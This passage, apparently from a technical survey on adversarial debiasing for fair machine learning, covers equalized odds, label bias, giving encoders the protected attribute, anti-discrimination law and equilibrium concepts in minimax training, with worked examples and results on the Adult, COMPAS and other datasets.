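R and S remain correlated because Y and S are. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) requires zero conditional leakage and separately caps the correlation between R and S. A designer who wants some of each property can choose the cap, but this reduces performance on the task.

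#### When the input falls short

Real inputs rarely determine the label. An encoder can then sometimes predict Y better by using information about S, and the two terms compete again. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studies this trade-off for predictors that see both X and S. It starts from an accounting identity:

I(R;Y) + I(R;S|Y) = I(R;Y,S).

All the information R carries about the pair (Y, S) is either task information or conditional leakage. This identity does not force a conflict between the two, since an encoder may be able to make all of it task information.

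Where a conflict does exist, Xu proves that each further cut in leakage of the same size loses at least as much task information as the one before. This holds along the best achievable curve, provided the designer may choose between predictors at random and reveal which one was drawn. The curve for the Bank dataset, with about 45,000 records, had a sharp bend. Most of the leakage could be removed with little loss of task information, but removing the last part lost much more. A designer who insists on exactly zero leakage may therefore lose a lot of task information for a very small further reduction.

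Xu also argues against using an adversary when Ŷ, Y and S take only a few values. A poorly trained adversary underestimates leakage, while an estimate from counts overestimates it slightly on average. In experiments on five datasets, training against the count-based estimate gave steadier trade-off curves than adversarial training, and often better ones at low leakage. Counting works for predictions but not for a representation made of dozens of continuous numbers, so an adversary or a kernel measure of dependence is still useful there.

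### The Adult experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the label-aware game on the Adult data, where X clearly does not determine Y. Their predictor was a logistic regression, and their adversary was only slightly more complicated. Its inputs were the predictor's score s, s × Y, and s × (1 − Y), so it could learn different relationships between score and sex for high and low earners.

Zhang and colleagues' first runs often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They attribute this to local minima, and found that raising the adversary's weight during training helped. The form of the adversary may also have contributed. All three of its inputs are near zero when s is, so for people with very low scores its output is almost the same whatever their label. Proposition 3 requires an adversary that can represent every function of the prediction and the label, and this one cannot.

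Adding the adversary lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The table shows the error rates by sex and two rows calculated from the published counts, all as percentages.

| | Women, no adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, no adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| False negative rate | 44.9 | 44.6 | 36.7 | 43.5 |
| Share marked as high earners | 8.2 | 11.8 | 25.4 | 21.9 |
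| Overall error | 7.1 | 10.6 | 17.4 | 17.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report that neither of the remaining gaps between the sexes is statistically significant, with p-values of 0.25 for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives. But a non-significant gap is not necessarily small. The test set has only 590 high-earning women, and the model missed 263 of them, compared with 1,416 of 3,256 high-earning men. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in false negative rates runs from about 3 points lower for women to about 5 points higher. This is consistent with equal rates, but also with a model that misses high-earning women noticeably more often. The gap in false positive rates is estimated much more precisely, with an interval less than 2 points wide.

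The conditional leakage of the yes-or-no predictions was about 0.011 bits without the adversary and 0.00007 bits with it. Xu's formula gives an upward error of about 0.00009 bits for such estimates at this sample size, so the leakage with the adversary is indistinguishable from zero. The leakage without the adversary was small, but it was enough for a false positive rate nearly four times as high for men as for women.

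The debiased model made 249 more errors than the original, 191 of them on women, who make up a third of the records. Nearly all of those 191 came from marking low-earning women as high earners. Whether these errors are harmful depends on how the model is used. A lender would approve some applicants who may struggle to repay, and a need-based scholarship scheme would wrongly exclude some women who qualify.

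### Equal error rates and equal accuracy

As the table shows, equalized odds does not give both groups the same accuracy: the debiased model got 10.6% of women wrong and 17.9% of men. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, explain the difference. Let f be the false positive rate and m the false negative rate, both the same in each group. The groups' overall error rates then differ by

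(gap between the base rates) × |f − m|.

On the Adult data, the gap between base rates is 19.1 points, f is about 6.8% and m is about 43.7%, which predicts a difference of 7.0 points. The actual difference is 7.3 points. It arises because the model makes errors more often on high earners, and a larger share of men than women are high earners.

To equalise accuracy as well, a designer has to reduce the gap between f and m. Zhao and colleagues do this by training the predictor on the balanced error rate, f + m, which gives people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0 the same total weight however rare either label is. They also train two adversaries, one on each label, and score each with the balanced error rate across the two groups. Otherwise, an adversary trained on the Adult data's high earners, who are mostly men, could score well by always predicting "man". Minimising error rates directly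 is computationally intractable, so in practice they minimise a weighted log loss.

They prove two further results about a representation that is conditionally independent of S. The first bounds the demographic parity gap. With equalized odds, the share of positive predictions in a group with base rate b is f + b(1 − m − f), so the difference between the groups is the base-rate gap multiplied by |1 − m − f|. This difference cannot exceed the base-rate gap, which is the difference a perfect predictor would show. In Zhang's experiment, the difference between the groups fell from 17.2 points to 10.0.

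The other result concerns Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the sum of the two groups' errors. For a predictor that does better than chance, substituting the new expression for the parity gap makes this bound equal to the base-rate gap multiplied by f + m. The bound falls as the predictor improves, and it is zero for R = Y in the worked population. Zhao and colleagues also give an upper bound on the sum, 2(f + m), so a low balanced error rate ensures that neither group's error is large.

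In the experiments on the Adult data, the other methods left an error gap of around 12 points between the sexes. The balanced method almost closed this gap at the largest weight, but the sum of the groups' errors rose considerably. Only about a quarter of the people in this dataset are high earners, so giving them half the total weight produces many false positives. The balanced method did better on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. There, 40.0% of white and 52.9% of Black defendants had reoffended, so the two labels are about equally common. All the fair-representation methods lost some accuracy as the weight rose, and the balanced method lost the least.

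Separate adversaries for each label are practical only when Y takes few values. For continuous outcomes such as medical insurance costs, Chi and colleagues give Y to a single adversary as an input. They show that the groups' squared errors can differ because the groups' labels have different distributions or because the model predicts differently for people with the same label. The encoder can affect only the second cause. On several of their five datasets, the version with a log-loss adversary failed to narrow the error gap, which they attribute to unstable training. A version that used the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution must shift to match another, was more reliable.

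After training, neither Zhao's method nor Chi's needs Y or S, whereas the correction that Hardt and colleagues apply to a finished classifier needs S for every new person. Checking later that equalized odds still holds, however, requires labels and group membership for the people the system has since handled, and a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Correlations that exist only in the training data

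Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, reach the label-aware condition from a different problem. They want image classifiers to ignore a feature that coincides with the label only because of how the data was collected. One of their examples is a driver-assistance system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning. Because aquaplaning is dangerous, engineers take the images of risky conditions at a special facility and the safe images on ordinary roads. A classifier can then do well in training by recognising the facility. Here S is the location, which is unrelated to the label once the system is in use.

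Reimers and colleagues prove, for linear relationships and a single numerical label, that the ideal classifier in this setting violates marginal independence on the training data but satisfies conditional independence. It detects the standing water and outputs the correct label. Because the label is correlated with location in the training images, the classifier's output is too. Among images with the same label, the output never varies, so it cannot depend on location. A label-blind penalty therefore counts against a classifier that already ignores location.

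They tested the idea on small images of crosses and squares. In training, every cross was green and every square violet, while in the test images colour and shape were independent. A network trained to recognise shape without debiasing classified 81.9% of the test images correctly. Three versions of their conditional method scored 84.0% to 85.4%. The label-aware method of Zhang and colleagues scored 74.7%, below the network without debiasing, and it did no better when colour was the label.

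That comparison is not entirely fair, because Reimers and colleagues tuned their own methods on these data but took the other methods' settings from the original papers. Their ablation is more convincing. They measured dependence in three ways, and conditioning on the label improved accuracy with all three, whether the task was shape or colour. With mutual information, accuracy on shape rose from 58.3% to 84.0%.

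Because colour and shape coincided perfectly in training, a conditional penalty could act only on slight variations of colour within each class. Much of its advantage over the unconditional penalty may come from leaving the useful feature intact. Results on photographs of cats and dogs with light or dark fur suggest the same. The conditional penalty beat the unconditional one at every level of correlation between species and fur colour, by up to 4.2 points. Excluding the two training sets in which fur and species coincided perfectly, it beat no debiasing by at most 1.8 points and did worse at one level of correlation.

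Reimers and colleagues are careful about how far the theorem extends. They note that when an employer predicts absence from work, sex affects the outcome in the world as well as in the training data, and they say many problems in algorithmic fairness are like this. In those cases, an accurate classifier's output will still differ between the groups when it is in use, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

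### When the label is itself biased

The main objection to the label-aware game is that it does not penalize bias already in the label. Suppose that 80% of both groups in the worked population are truly qualified, but that past decision-makers recorded three-quarters of the qualified people with S = 0 as unqualified. The recorded shares are then 80% and 20%, as before. Copying the recorded label still gives 100% accuracy with no conditional leakage and is still optimal at every γ. But it rejects 30 of the 40 qualified people with S = 0 and none in the other group. The objective does not distinguish this population from one in which the labels are right.

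Several papers make this objection. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives an example in which police are more likely to decide unfairly that members of minorities have violated parole, and equalized odds allows a classifier to preserve that bias. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) constructs a classifier that predicts historical labels perfectly and satisfies equalized odds, yet reinforces the disparity in those labels. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) extends the criticism to accuracy. It argues that if the labels are wrong for the people whom fairness is meant to help, a decision counted as an error may be the right one, and a measured trade-off between fairness and accuracy is partly a trade-off between fairness and past unfairness. On that view, the result of 100% against 70% in the worked population supports the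 label-aware game only if Y can be trusted.

Defenders of equalized odds reply that many labels are facts. Souverain and Égré (2024), in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, take income as their example. In their evaluation data, a corrected model marked 16% of people aged 17 to 29 as high earners and 59% of those aged 29 to 37. Despite this gap, which looks like age discrimination, the model recognised similar shares of the true high earners in each group, 89% of the younger and 88% of the older, and its false positive rates were 3% and 4%. It would hardly have treated a young person differently if they had been older and earned the same. To close the gap between 16% and 59%, the model would have to predict high incomes for young people who don't have them, and if a lender relied on those predictions, some of these people could default.

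Souverain and Égré accept that the argument has limits. Their counterexample is a credit dataset whose label is "good risk" or "bad risk". The label records somebody's judgement, which may already favour men, and a model that satisfies equalized odds would reproduce any such bias. For such labels, they think an unconditional criterion like demographic parity can be justified.

The distinction between facts and judgements is useful, but it doesn't settle every case, because an income record can be accurate and still reflect unequal pay. Souverain and Égré answer that changing a prediction does not change anyone's income, and that structural injustice is not evidence against the algorithm. This is persuasive if the decision ought to depend on current income, as a decision about affordable repayments probably should, but much less so if income is only a stand-in for ability or merit.

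#### A weaker condition that can survive biased labels

If the labelling errors go in only one direction, equal opportunity may work where equalized odds fails. In the earlier population, three-quarters of the qualified people with S = 0 have the wrong label. If X reveals who is truly qualified but not which labels are wrong, an unconstrained classifier that also receives S gets 90% of the recorded labels right by rejecting everyone with S = 0. A classifier that accepts exactly the qualified people gets only 70% right. Judged by the recorded labels, this second classifier satisfies equal opportunity, because its true positive rate is 100% in both groups. It violates equalized odds because it accepts 30 people with S = 0 whose records say "unqualified", which makes its false positive rate 75% in that group and 0% in the other.

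Equalized odds therefore forbids the correct classifier. Equal opportunity allows it, and the correct classifier is also the most accurate on the recorded labels among those with equal true positive rates. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a general version of this, under conditions on how severe the bias is. Demographic parity would also pick out the correct classifier in this example, because the true shares are equal, but the paper finds it inadequate for labelling bias in general. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) helps explain why recovery is possible. In its example of biased data, the distortion changes the recorded probabilities of Y = 1 but preserves their order, so choosing the right cut-off for each group still gives the right classifier.

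Training the adversary only on records with Y = 1, as Beutel and colleagues did, pushes the predictor toward equal true positive rates across groups. This doesn't help if X lets the predictor reproduce wrong labels, since copying them also gives equal true positive rates. It also doesn't help if some positive labels are wrong and their number differs between groups. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that enforcing fairness constraints without accounting for such errors can make outcomes more unequal.

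## Telling the encoder the protected attribute

Although the aim is to hide S, giving it to the encoder as an input cannot worsen the best achievable outcome, because the encoder can ignore any input. Access to S often improves that outcome, because X already contains some information about S, and an encoder that knows S can cancel out that information.

### Cancelling the trace

In Zhang's artificial example, u is the noisy measurement that tends to be higher when S = 1. The ordinary score, 0.7u + 0.7S, is positive when u is above 0 for people with S = 0, and when u is above −1 for people with S = 1. The debiased score, 0.6u − 0.6S + 0.6, has the same two cut-offs the other way round. The distributions that Zhang and colleagues specify give the following results, where "accept" means predicting Y = 1:

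| Rule | Accepts if S = 1 | Accepts if S = 0 | Share accepted, S = 1 | Share accepted, S = 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | u > −1 | u > 0 | 92% | 50% | 72% |
| Debiased score | u > 0 | u > −1 | 76% | 76% | 69% |
| Accept everyone | always | always | 100% | 100% | 63% |

A rule that uses only u and accepts equal shares of both groups can achieve almost no higher accuracy than the last row. Rejecting people with low values of u removes more of the group with S = 0. To restore the balance, the rule would also have to reject people with very high values, nearly all of whom have Y = 1. Using S therefore recovers about two-thirds of the accuracy otherwise lost under demographic parity.

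*On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) shows that the same subtraction works for normally distributed data. If X and S are jointly normal and correlated, an encoder that sees only X cannot produce an informative output that is independent of S, but an encoder that also sees S can subtract the part of X that S predicts. The remainder is independent of S and, when the correlation is 0.6, carries 0.74 bits of information about X.

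For variables with finitely many values, the matrix P(S|X) again determines what an encoder without access to S can do. Rassouli and Gündüz show that it can keep something useful about X while hiding S completely if and only if the matrix's columns are linearly dependent, which is always true when X has more values than S. In their example, S has two values and X has four, and the encoder can keep 0.91 of the 1.75 bits in X. Even with access to S, it could keep at most 1.31 bits.

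An encoder that sees both Y and S can always produce a representation that is informative about Y and independent of S, unless S determines Y. The proof needs only one group in which both labels occur. Within that group, the encoder sends R = 1 slightly more often for one label and less often for the other, keeping the group's overall rate of R = 1 unchanged. R then carries some information about Y and none about S.

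### The 70% code

In the worked population, an encoder without S can reach independence only by sending a constant, which leaves the predictor right 50% of the time. An encoder that also sees S can copy most labels and change selected ones. It flips 3/8 of the Y = 1 cases in the group with S = 1, and 3/8 of the Y = 0 cases in the other group. Out of 100 people:

| | R = 1 | R = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1, Y = 1 | 25 | 15 |
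| S = 1, Y = 0 | 0 | 10 |
| S = 0, Y = 1 | 10 | 0 |
| S = 0, Y = 0 | 15 | 25 |

Each group now has 25 people with R = 1 and 25 with R = 0, so R alone gives no information about S. R matches the label for 70 people, the most possible under Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error.

An encoder with S does better than one without it because it can choose which labels to flip. In this population, 80 people in 100 have a label that matches their group (Y = S). Flipping one of these labels weakens the link between R and S, whereas flipping one of the other 20 strengthens it. An encoder without S flips both kinds at random, so each percentage point of error lowers the adversary's accuracy by only 0.6 points. With S, the encoder flips only matching labels, and each point of error lowers the adversary's accuracy by a full point.

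Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar (2017), in *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms*, derive the best possible trade-off for a family of populations that includes this one. Their formulas give the least information about S, in bits, that R must reveal at each error rate:

| Share of labels wrong | Encoder sees only Y | Encoder sees Y and S |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.278 | 0.278 |
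| 10% | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| 20% | 0.096 | 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.042 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues prove that access to S makes no difference to an encoder that sees Y if all the dependence between Y and S comes from a shared component that can be determined exactly from either one. For example, Y and S might both include a person's region and be otherwise unrelated. If the dependence takes any other form, seeing S strictly helps under at least one way of scoring task errors.

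#### The code under log loss

The flipping code has the lowest error rate, but sending blanks instead of flipped labels gives a lower log loss, which is how the game scores the predictor. In each group, the encoder sends the true label for 10 people with each label and a blank for the remaining 30. R is again independent of S, and a predictor that guesses on the blanks is again right 70% of the time. But the uncertainty about Y falls from 0.88 bits to 0.6, because the blanks show which predictions are guesses.

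Access to S also removes the jump that occurred at γ = 3.6 in the label-blind game. For this population, the optimal encoder with S copies every label until γ reaches about 1.5, then starts replacing matching labels with blanks. The share of people blanked rises gradually towards 60% as γ grows but never reaches it, so some leakage remains at every finite γ. At γ = 3, the encoder blanks 46% of people, and the predictor is right 77% of the time and the adversary 57%. Without S, their accuracies at the same γ are 100% and 80%.

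Both codes need some way to choose which people to flip or blank, such as random noise or irrelevant detail in X. They also protect S only against someone who doesn't know Y.

### When the adversary knows the label

In the label-aware game, the encoder gains nothing from S in the worked population, because R = Y is already optimal. S can help when X predicts Y imperfectly, and more reliably for one group than for the other.

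Suppose that half of each group has Y = 1 and that X is a yes-or-no signal of Y. The signal is right for 90% of the group with S = 1 and 70% of the group with S = 0, regardless of the label. Copying X gives 80% accuracy overall. An adversary without Y gets no information about S from the copy, because the signal is positive for half of each group. But an adversary given Y can detect when the signal is wrong, and wrong signals are three times as common in the group with S = 0. The conditional leakage about S given Y is 0.047 bits.

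An encoder that sees only X cannot remove this leakage without discarding the signal. Let r₁ and r₀ be the probabilities that it sends R = 1 after a positive and a negative signal. Among people with Y = 1, conditional independence requires

0.9r₁ + 0.1r₀ = 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₀,

which holds only if r₁ = r₀. The encoder must ignore the signal, and accuracy falls to 50%. An encoder that also sees S can flip the signal for a random quarter of the group with S = 1. The signal is then right for 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of that group, the same as in the other group, so accuracy is 70% for everyone.

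This solution does not help the group with the poorer signal. It equalises the error rates only by making predictions worse for the other group, and no better solution exists, because nothing in X or S can make the 70% signal more accurate. Collecting better data about the second group would raise the limit on its accuracy, which no encoder can do. At moderate weights, the game may not require exact equality. Without S, sending a constant beats copying X only when γ exceeds about 5.9.

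### The evidence from Xie's experiments

Xie and colleagues give a second reason for providing S, which applies even when the goal isn't to hide S. The same X can mean different things depending on S. The word "gift" means "poison" in German, so a translation system needs the source language to interpret it. Similarly, an encoder can learn to brighten dark photographs if S marks them as dark. They therefore model P(Y|X,S) rather than P(Y|X).

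Only their translation experiment tests this design choice separately. In the full model, each source language has its own encoder. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English:

| Model | From French | From German |
|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, no adversary | 35.5 | 27.7 |
| Separate encoders, no adversary | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| Shared encoder, with adversary | 35.4 | 27.7 |
| Separate encoders, with adversary | 36.1 | 28.1 |

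Neither change helped without the other, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that separate encoders help only by adding parameters. The gains are small, though, and Xie and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. The experiment tests whether separate processing makes the two languages easier to align. It provides little evidence about the value of S as information, because any network can recognise French or German from the words.

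The other experiments compare whole methods, so they cannot isolate the effect of giving the encoder S. On the Adult data, Xie's model predicted income with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% and 81.3% for two earlier methods of learning fair representations. On the German credit data, with gender as S, it predicted credit ratings with 74.4% accuracy, compared with 72.3% and 72.7% for the earlier methods. That dataset has only 1,000 records, so the smaller difference of 1.7 percentage points amounts to about 17 people. For people whose gender was the less common one for their credit rating, accuracy averaged 67.6%, up from 64.8% for a baseline without fairness constraints.

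On the Yale faces, the better of two earlier methods identified 85% of people correctly, four percentage points fewer than Xie's model, and left the lighting just as easy to guess as Xie's model did. Lighting is visible in the photographs, so here too S probably added little that the encoder could not have inferred from the input.

### Treating like people differently

An encoder that uses S treats people with identical inputs differently. In Zhang's example, the debiased score accepts a person with u = −0.5 if S = 0 and rejects them if S = 1. In the 70% code, everyone with Y = 1 in one group is accepted, while three in eight of those in the other are rejected.

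Giving the encoder the protected attribute S can conflict with anti-discrimination law. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe two kinds of discrimination recognised under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Disparate treatment includes decisions explicitly based on a protected characteristic and intentional discrimination through proxies. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. Using S as an input to avoid disparate impact can reduce differences in outcomes, but it risks disparate treatment.

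A common compromise is to use S in training but withhold it from the finished model, as adversarial debiasing does when the encoder takes only X as input. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Censored and Fair Universal Representations using Generative Adversarial Models* that S still shapes the encoder through the adversary.

Lipton and colleagues argue that the compromise often fails to achieve its own aims. In their simulated hiring data, past employers chose people only by work experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. A model trained to hire men and women at similar rates without seeing sex gave weight to hair length, which had nothing to do with the job. It rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the ordinary model would have rejected. If X reveals S exactly, a flexible enough model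 can reconstruct S and apply any rule that uses it, even though S is not an input.

They also prove that, for given acceptance rates in the two groups, the most accurate rule uses S to set a separate cut-off for each group, as Sharma's optimal classifier does. A rule that never sees S can at best match its accuracy. This supports giving S to the encoder, but only if the labels are a sound basis for ranking people.

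*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) explains the hair-length effect for numerical predictions such as salaries. With S available, the best prediction that satisfies demographic parity preserves the order within each group. Someone at the 80th percentile of their group receives the weighted average of the groups' 80th-percentile predictions. Without S, the best prediction depends on the expected outcome given X and on how strongly X points to one group or the other. The model thus relies on an estimate of S, and it can rank a person below someone in the same group who has a lower expected outcome.

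S can therefore influence a decision even when it is withheld. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that relying on proxies can reinforce stereotypes. Its example is an admissions model that achieves parity by favouring applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, which encourages women to stay in those fields. However, Lipton and colleagues note that the legality of openly using S to reduce disparities is debated, and Divol and Gaucher observe that the law may prohibit using S or that S may be unavailable.

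### Missing and noisy attributes

People may decline to give S, or give it only in a form that protects their privacy. Under local differential privacy, each person's S is flipped with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) before anyone collects it. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but more flips, with a flip probability of about 27% at ε = 1 and 38% at ε = 0.5.

A noisy S is still useful as an input. If the encoder in the worked population sees Y and the noisy S and knows the flip rate, it can keep R exactly independent of the true S by flipping more labels than the 70% code does. Accuracy then falls to 64% when 27% of the recorded values are wrong, to 59% when 38% are wrong, and to 50% only when the recorded values are pure noise.

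Noise also affects training when the encoder never receives S. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that more noise in S made adversarial debiasing less effective, because the adversary learned from wrong values. The paper's method, FairSP, assumes that a small share of records has the correct S. It estimates the flip rates from these records, trains a model to correct the noisy values, then trains adversaries on the clean and corrected values.

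With 20% clean records and ε = 1, the gap in true positive rates between men and women on the Adult data was 5.3 percentage points without debiasing. It was 4.1 points when the adversary used only the clean records, no better than deleting S. Combining clean and uncorrected records gave 3.2 points and FairSP gave 1.3, although the result varied considerably between runs. Accuracy barely changed. On COMPAS, with race as S, the gap fell only from 12.9 points to 11.7.

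The accompanying theorem guarantees that FairSP achieves equal opportunity at the global optimum, but one of its assumptions is doubtful. It assumes that, among people with Y = 1, the representation and the corrected attribute are independent given the true S. Chen, Liang and colleagues compute both from the same X, so a feature such as occupation can make them dependent even among people with the same S.

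## Which kind of equilibrium the game has and whether training reaches it

Every optimum so far assumes that the encoder chooses first and the adversary then gives its best response. If the encoder chooses optimally, anticipating that response, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the better-known Nash equilibrium, there is no order of play, and each player's strategy is the best one when the others' strategies are held fixed. The two equilibria can differ greatly. Training adjusts all the networks in small steps and may reach neither.

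The proofs use the Stackelberg version. The entropies H(S|R) in Xie's reduction and H(S|R,Y) in Chi's appear only because the adversary responds optimally to any encoder. Zhang and colleagues also assume an optimal adversary in Propositions 2 and 3. This order of play also suits the purpose, since an attacker can study the finished encoder. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) notes that most machine-learning applications need the sequential version.

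The order of play would not matter if the objective were convex in the minimising player's choices and concave in the maximising player's. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives small examples where it does matter. In one, the first player picks x to minimise sin(x + y) and the second picks y to maximise it. For any x and y, at least one player can do better by changing their choice, so no Nash equilibrium exists. If the first player has to move first, the second can always pick a y that brings the sine up to 1, so every x is a Stackelberg solution.

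Another of their examples is closer to debiasing. The payoff is −x² + 5xy − y², and both players start at 0. If y stays at 0, the first player gains by moving, because the payoff falls to −x². But the second player would respond by setting y to 2.5x, which raises the payoff to 5.25x², so a first player who expects this response stays at 0. The point (0, 0) is therefore a Stackelberg solution but not a Nash equilibrium.

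### The worked population again

The constant code of the label-blind game has the same property. When γ exceeds 3.6, the best encoder that sees only X gives everyone the same value, and the adversary can do no better than report 50% for each group. If the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and predictor switch to R = Y, the uncertainty about Y drops from 1 bit to 0, the adversary's loss stays at 1 bit, and the objective falls from 1 − γ to −γ.

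The adversary cannot prevent this by planning a reaction to values that the constant code never sends. Say the code always sends 0, and the adversary would report probability q for S = 1 if it ever saw a 1. The encoder can use 1 to mean Y = 1 or to mean Y = 0. Averaged over these two options, the adversary's loss on people who get a 1 is

−½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q),

which is at least 1 bit for every q. At least one of the options therefore conveys the whole label without lowering the adversary's loss.

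The encoder and predictor can also improve on R = Y by changing together. Against an adversary that has learned to output 80% and 20%, they can both swap the meanings of 0 and 1. The predictor remains perfect, while the adversary's accuracy falls from 80% to 20% and its loss rises to 1.92 bits. The label-blind game on this population has no Nash equilibrium in fixed strategies. The averaging argument shows that the encoder and predictor can reach −γ or lower against any fixed adversary, but an adversary that responds to them always keeps them above −γ.

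An equilibrium does exist if the encoder and predictor can randomise in secret. They toss a coin to decide whether R is Y or its opposite, so the predictor is always right and the adversary is right half the time. This offers no real protection, because an attacker who trains on the encoder's actual outputs soon learns which code they chose.

In the label-aware game, none of these gains exist. Suppose R = Y and the adversary ignores R and reports the group shares for each label. The adversary's loss is then 0.722 bits whatever the encoder does, the predictor's loss is already 0, and R gives the adversary no information beyond Y. This outcome is both a Nash and a Stackelberg equilibrium at every γ.

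So far we have treated the encoder and predictor as one player. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) treats the three networks as separate players and shows that this can change the equilibria. In its example, two players minimize ½(w₁² + 4w₁w₂ + w₂² − w₃²) and the third maximizes it. No player gains by moving alone from (0, 0, 0), but the first two can lower the value from 0 to −1 by moving together to w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1.

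The label-blind game behaves the same way. If the predictor and adversary both ignore R, an encoder acting alone gains nothing by sending the label. If R = Y and the predictor assigns probability 1 to the label it reads from R, an encoder that swaps the code while the other players stay fixed makes the predictor's loss infinite. The outcome at γ = 3 was an equilibrium only in the sense that no player could gain by changing its strategy alone.

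| Outcome | Stackelberg | Nash, encoder and predictor as a team | Nash, three separate players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-blind, R = Y | if γ is below 3.6 | no | yes |
| Label-blind, constant R | if γ is above 3.6 | no | yes |
| Label-aware, R = Y | yes | yes | yes |

The three-player definition accepts too much to be useful here, since it allows both full leakage and a useless representation at every weight.

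#### The same divide in generative networks

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves a similar result for generative adversarial networks. If the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the discriminator gives the same output for every input. The label-aware game on the worked population is comparable because the encoder can reach both of its ideals together. The paper also shows that if a linear generator is restricted so that its output cannot spread as widely as normally distributed data, several standard versions of the game have no Nash equilibrium, although one still exists under other restrictions.

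They also tested trained networks, running three standard designs on two image datasets for 200,000 generator steps, then freezing the discriminator and training the generator for another 10,000. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its score. The score improved quickly in all six cases while the images lost their quality, which showed that the generators had been good only against discriminators that kept updating.

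Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a compromise, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may respond but is penalized for moving far from its current strategy. According to *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021), this becomes the Nash equilibrium when the penalty is very large and the Stackelberg equilibrium as the penalty vanishes. A Stackelberg equilibrium is also much easier to guarantee. Jin and colleagues note that one always exists if the payoff is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets.

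### Zhang's update and where it can stop

Zhang and colleagues do not train by simply following the gradient of the weighted objective. Let g be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the predictor's weights, and let a be the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The predictor moves in the direction opposite to

g − (projection of g onto a) − γa.

The projection is the part of g that lies along a, and the rule sets it to zero when a is zero. Without the projection term, a step that improves the task could also lower the adversary's loss. With it, a small step of size η raises that loss by about ηγ|a|², whatever the task gradient is.

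Proposition 1 concerns the end of training. Write L(W, U) for the adversary's loss when the predictor has weights W and the adversary has weights U. The proposition assumes that

- L is convex in U and concave in W;
- some weights W₀ give everyone the same prediction;
- some weights U₀ make the adversary ignore the prediction, and are its best choice when the prediction is constant;
- training converges, to W* and U*.

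It concludes that L(W*, U*) = L(W*, U₀), so the adversary gains nothing from seeing the prediction. The proof is a chain:

L(W*, U₀) ≥ L(W*, U*) ≥ L(W₀, U*) ≥ L(W₀, U₀) = L(W*, U₀).

The first inequality holds because a converged adversary cannot lower its loss by moving to U₀, and the second because a converged predictor cannot raise the adversary's loss by moving to W₀. The third holds because U₀ is the best reply to a constant prediction. The final equality holds because an adversary that ignores the prediction has the same loss for every W. Since the chain begins and ends with the same quantity, all the terms are equal.

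The second inequality requires L to be concave in W, which fails even for simple models. If the predictor outputs a linear score and the adversary is a logistic regression on that score, L is convex in W, so a point where its gradient vanishes is where the predictor hides S least effectively from that adversary. The proposition also assumes convergence, so it cannot show that training converges.

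#### What a fixed point requires

At an exact fixed point of the update, the predictor must be at a stationary point of the task loss alone, a consequence missing from the proposition. The projection leaves only the part of g perpendicular to a, while γa is parallel to a, so the two cannot cancel. Both must therefore be zero, which requires a to be zero. The projection then removes nothing from g, so g must be zero as well.

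For the logistic regression in the Adult experiment, an exact fixed point is the ordinary model without debiasing. The debiased model made different predictions, so training did not end at such a point. In the worked population, label-aware training has an exact fixed point at R = Y, where the task loss cannot improve and the adversary does not use R.

Training can still converge to a point that is not a fixed point, because the projection jumps when a reaches zero. Suppose the task loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)² and the adversary's loss is −½w₁², so that only w₁ = 0 hides S. While w₁ is nonzero, the projection removes the w₁ component of the task gradient, and the weights approach (0, 1), the best predictor that hides S completely. At exactly (0, 1), the projection vanishes and the rule moves w₁ back towards 1.

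Ordinary gradient training on the same two losses stops at w₁ = 1/(1 + γ), which hides S only partly. The projected update is therefore stricter than its nominal weight suggests, and thresholds such as γ = 3.6 do not apply to it.

#### The settings behind the Adult result

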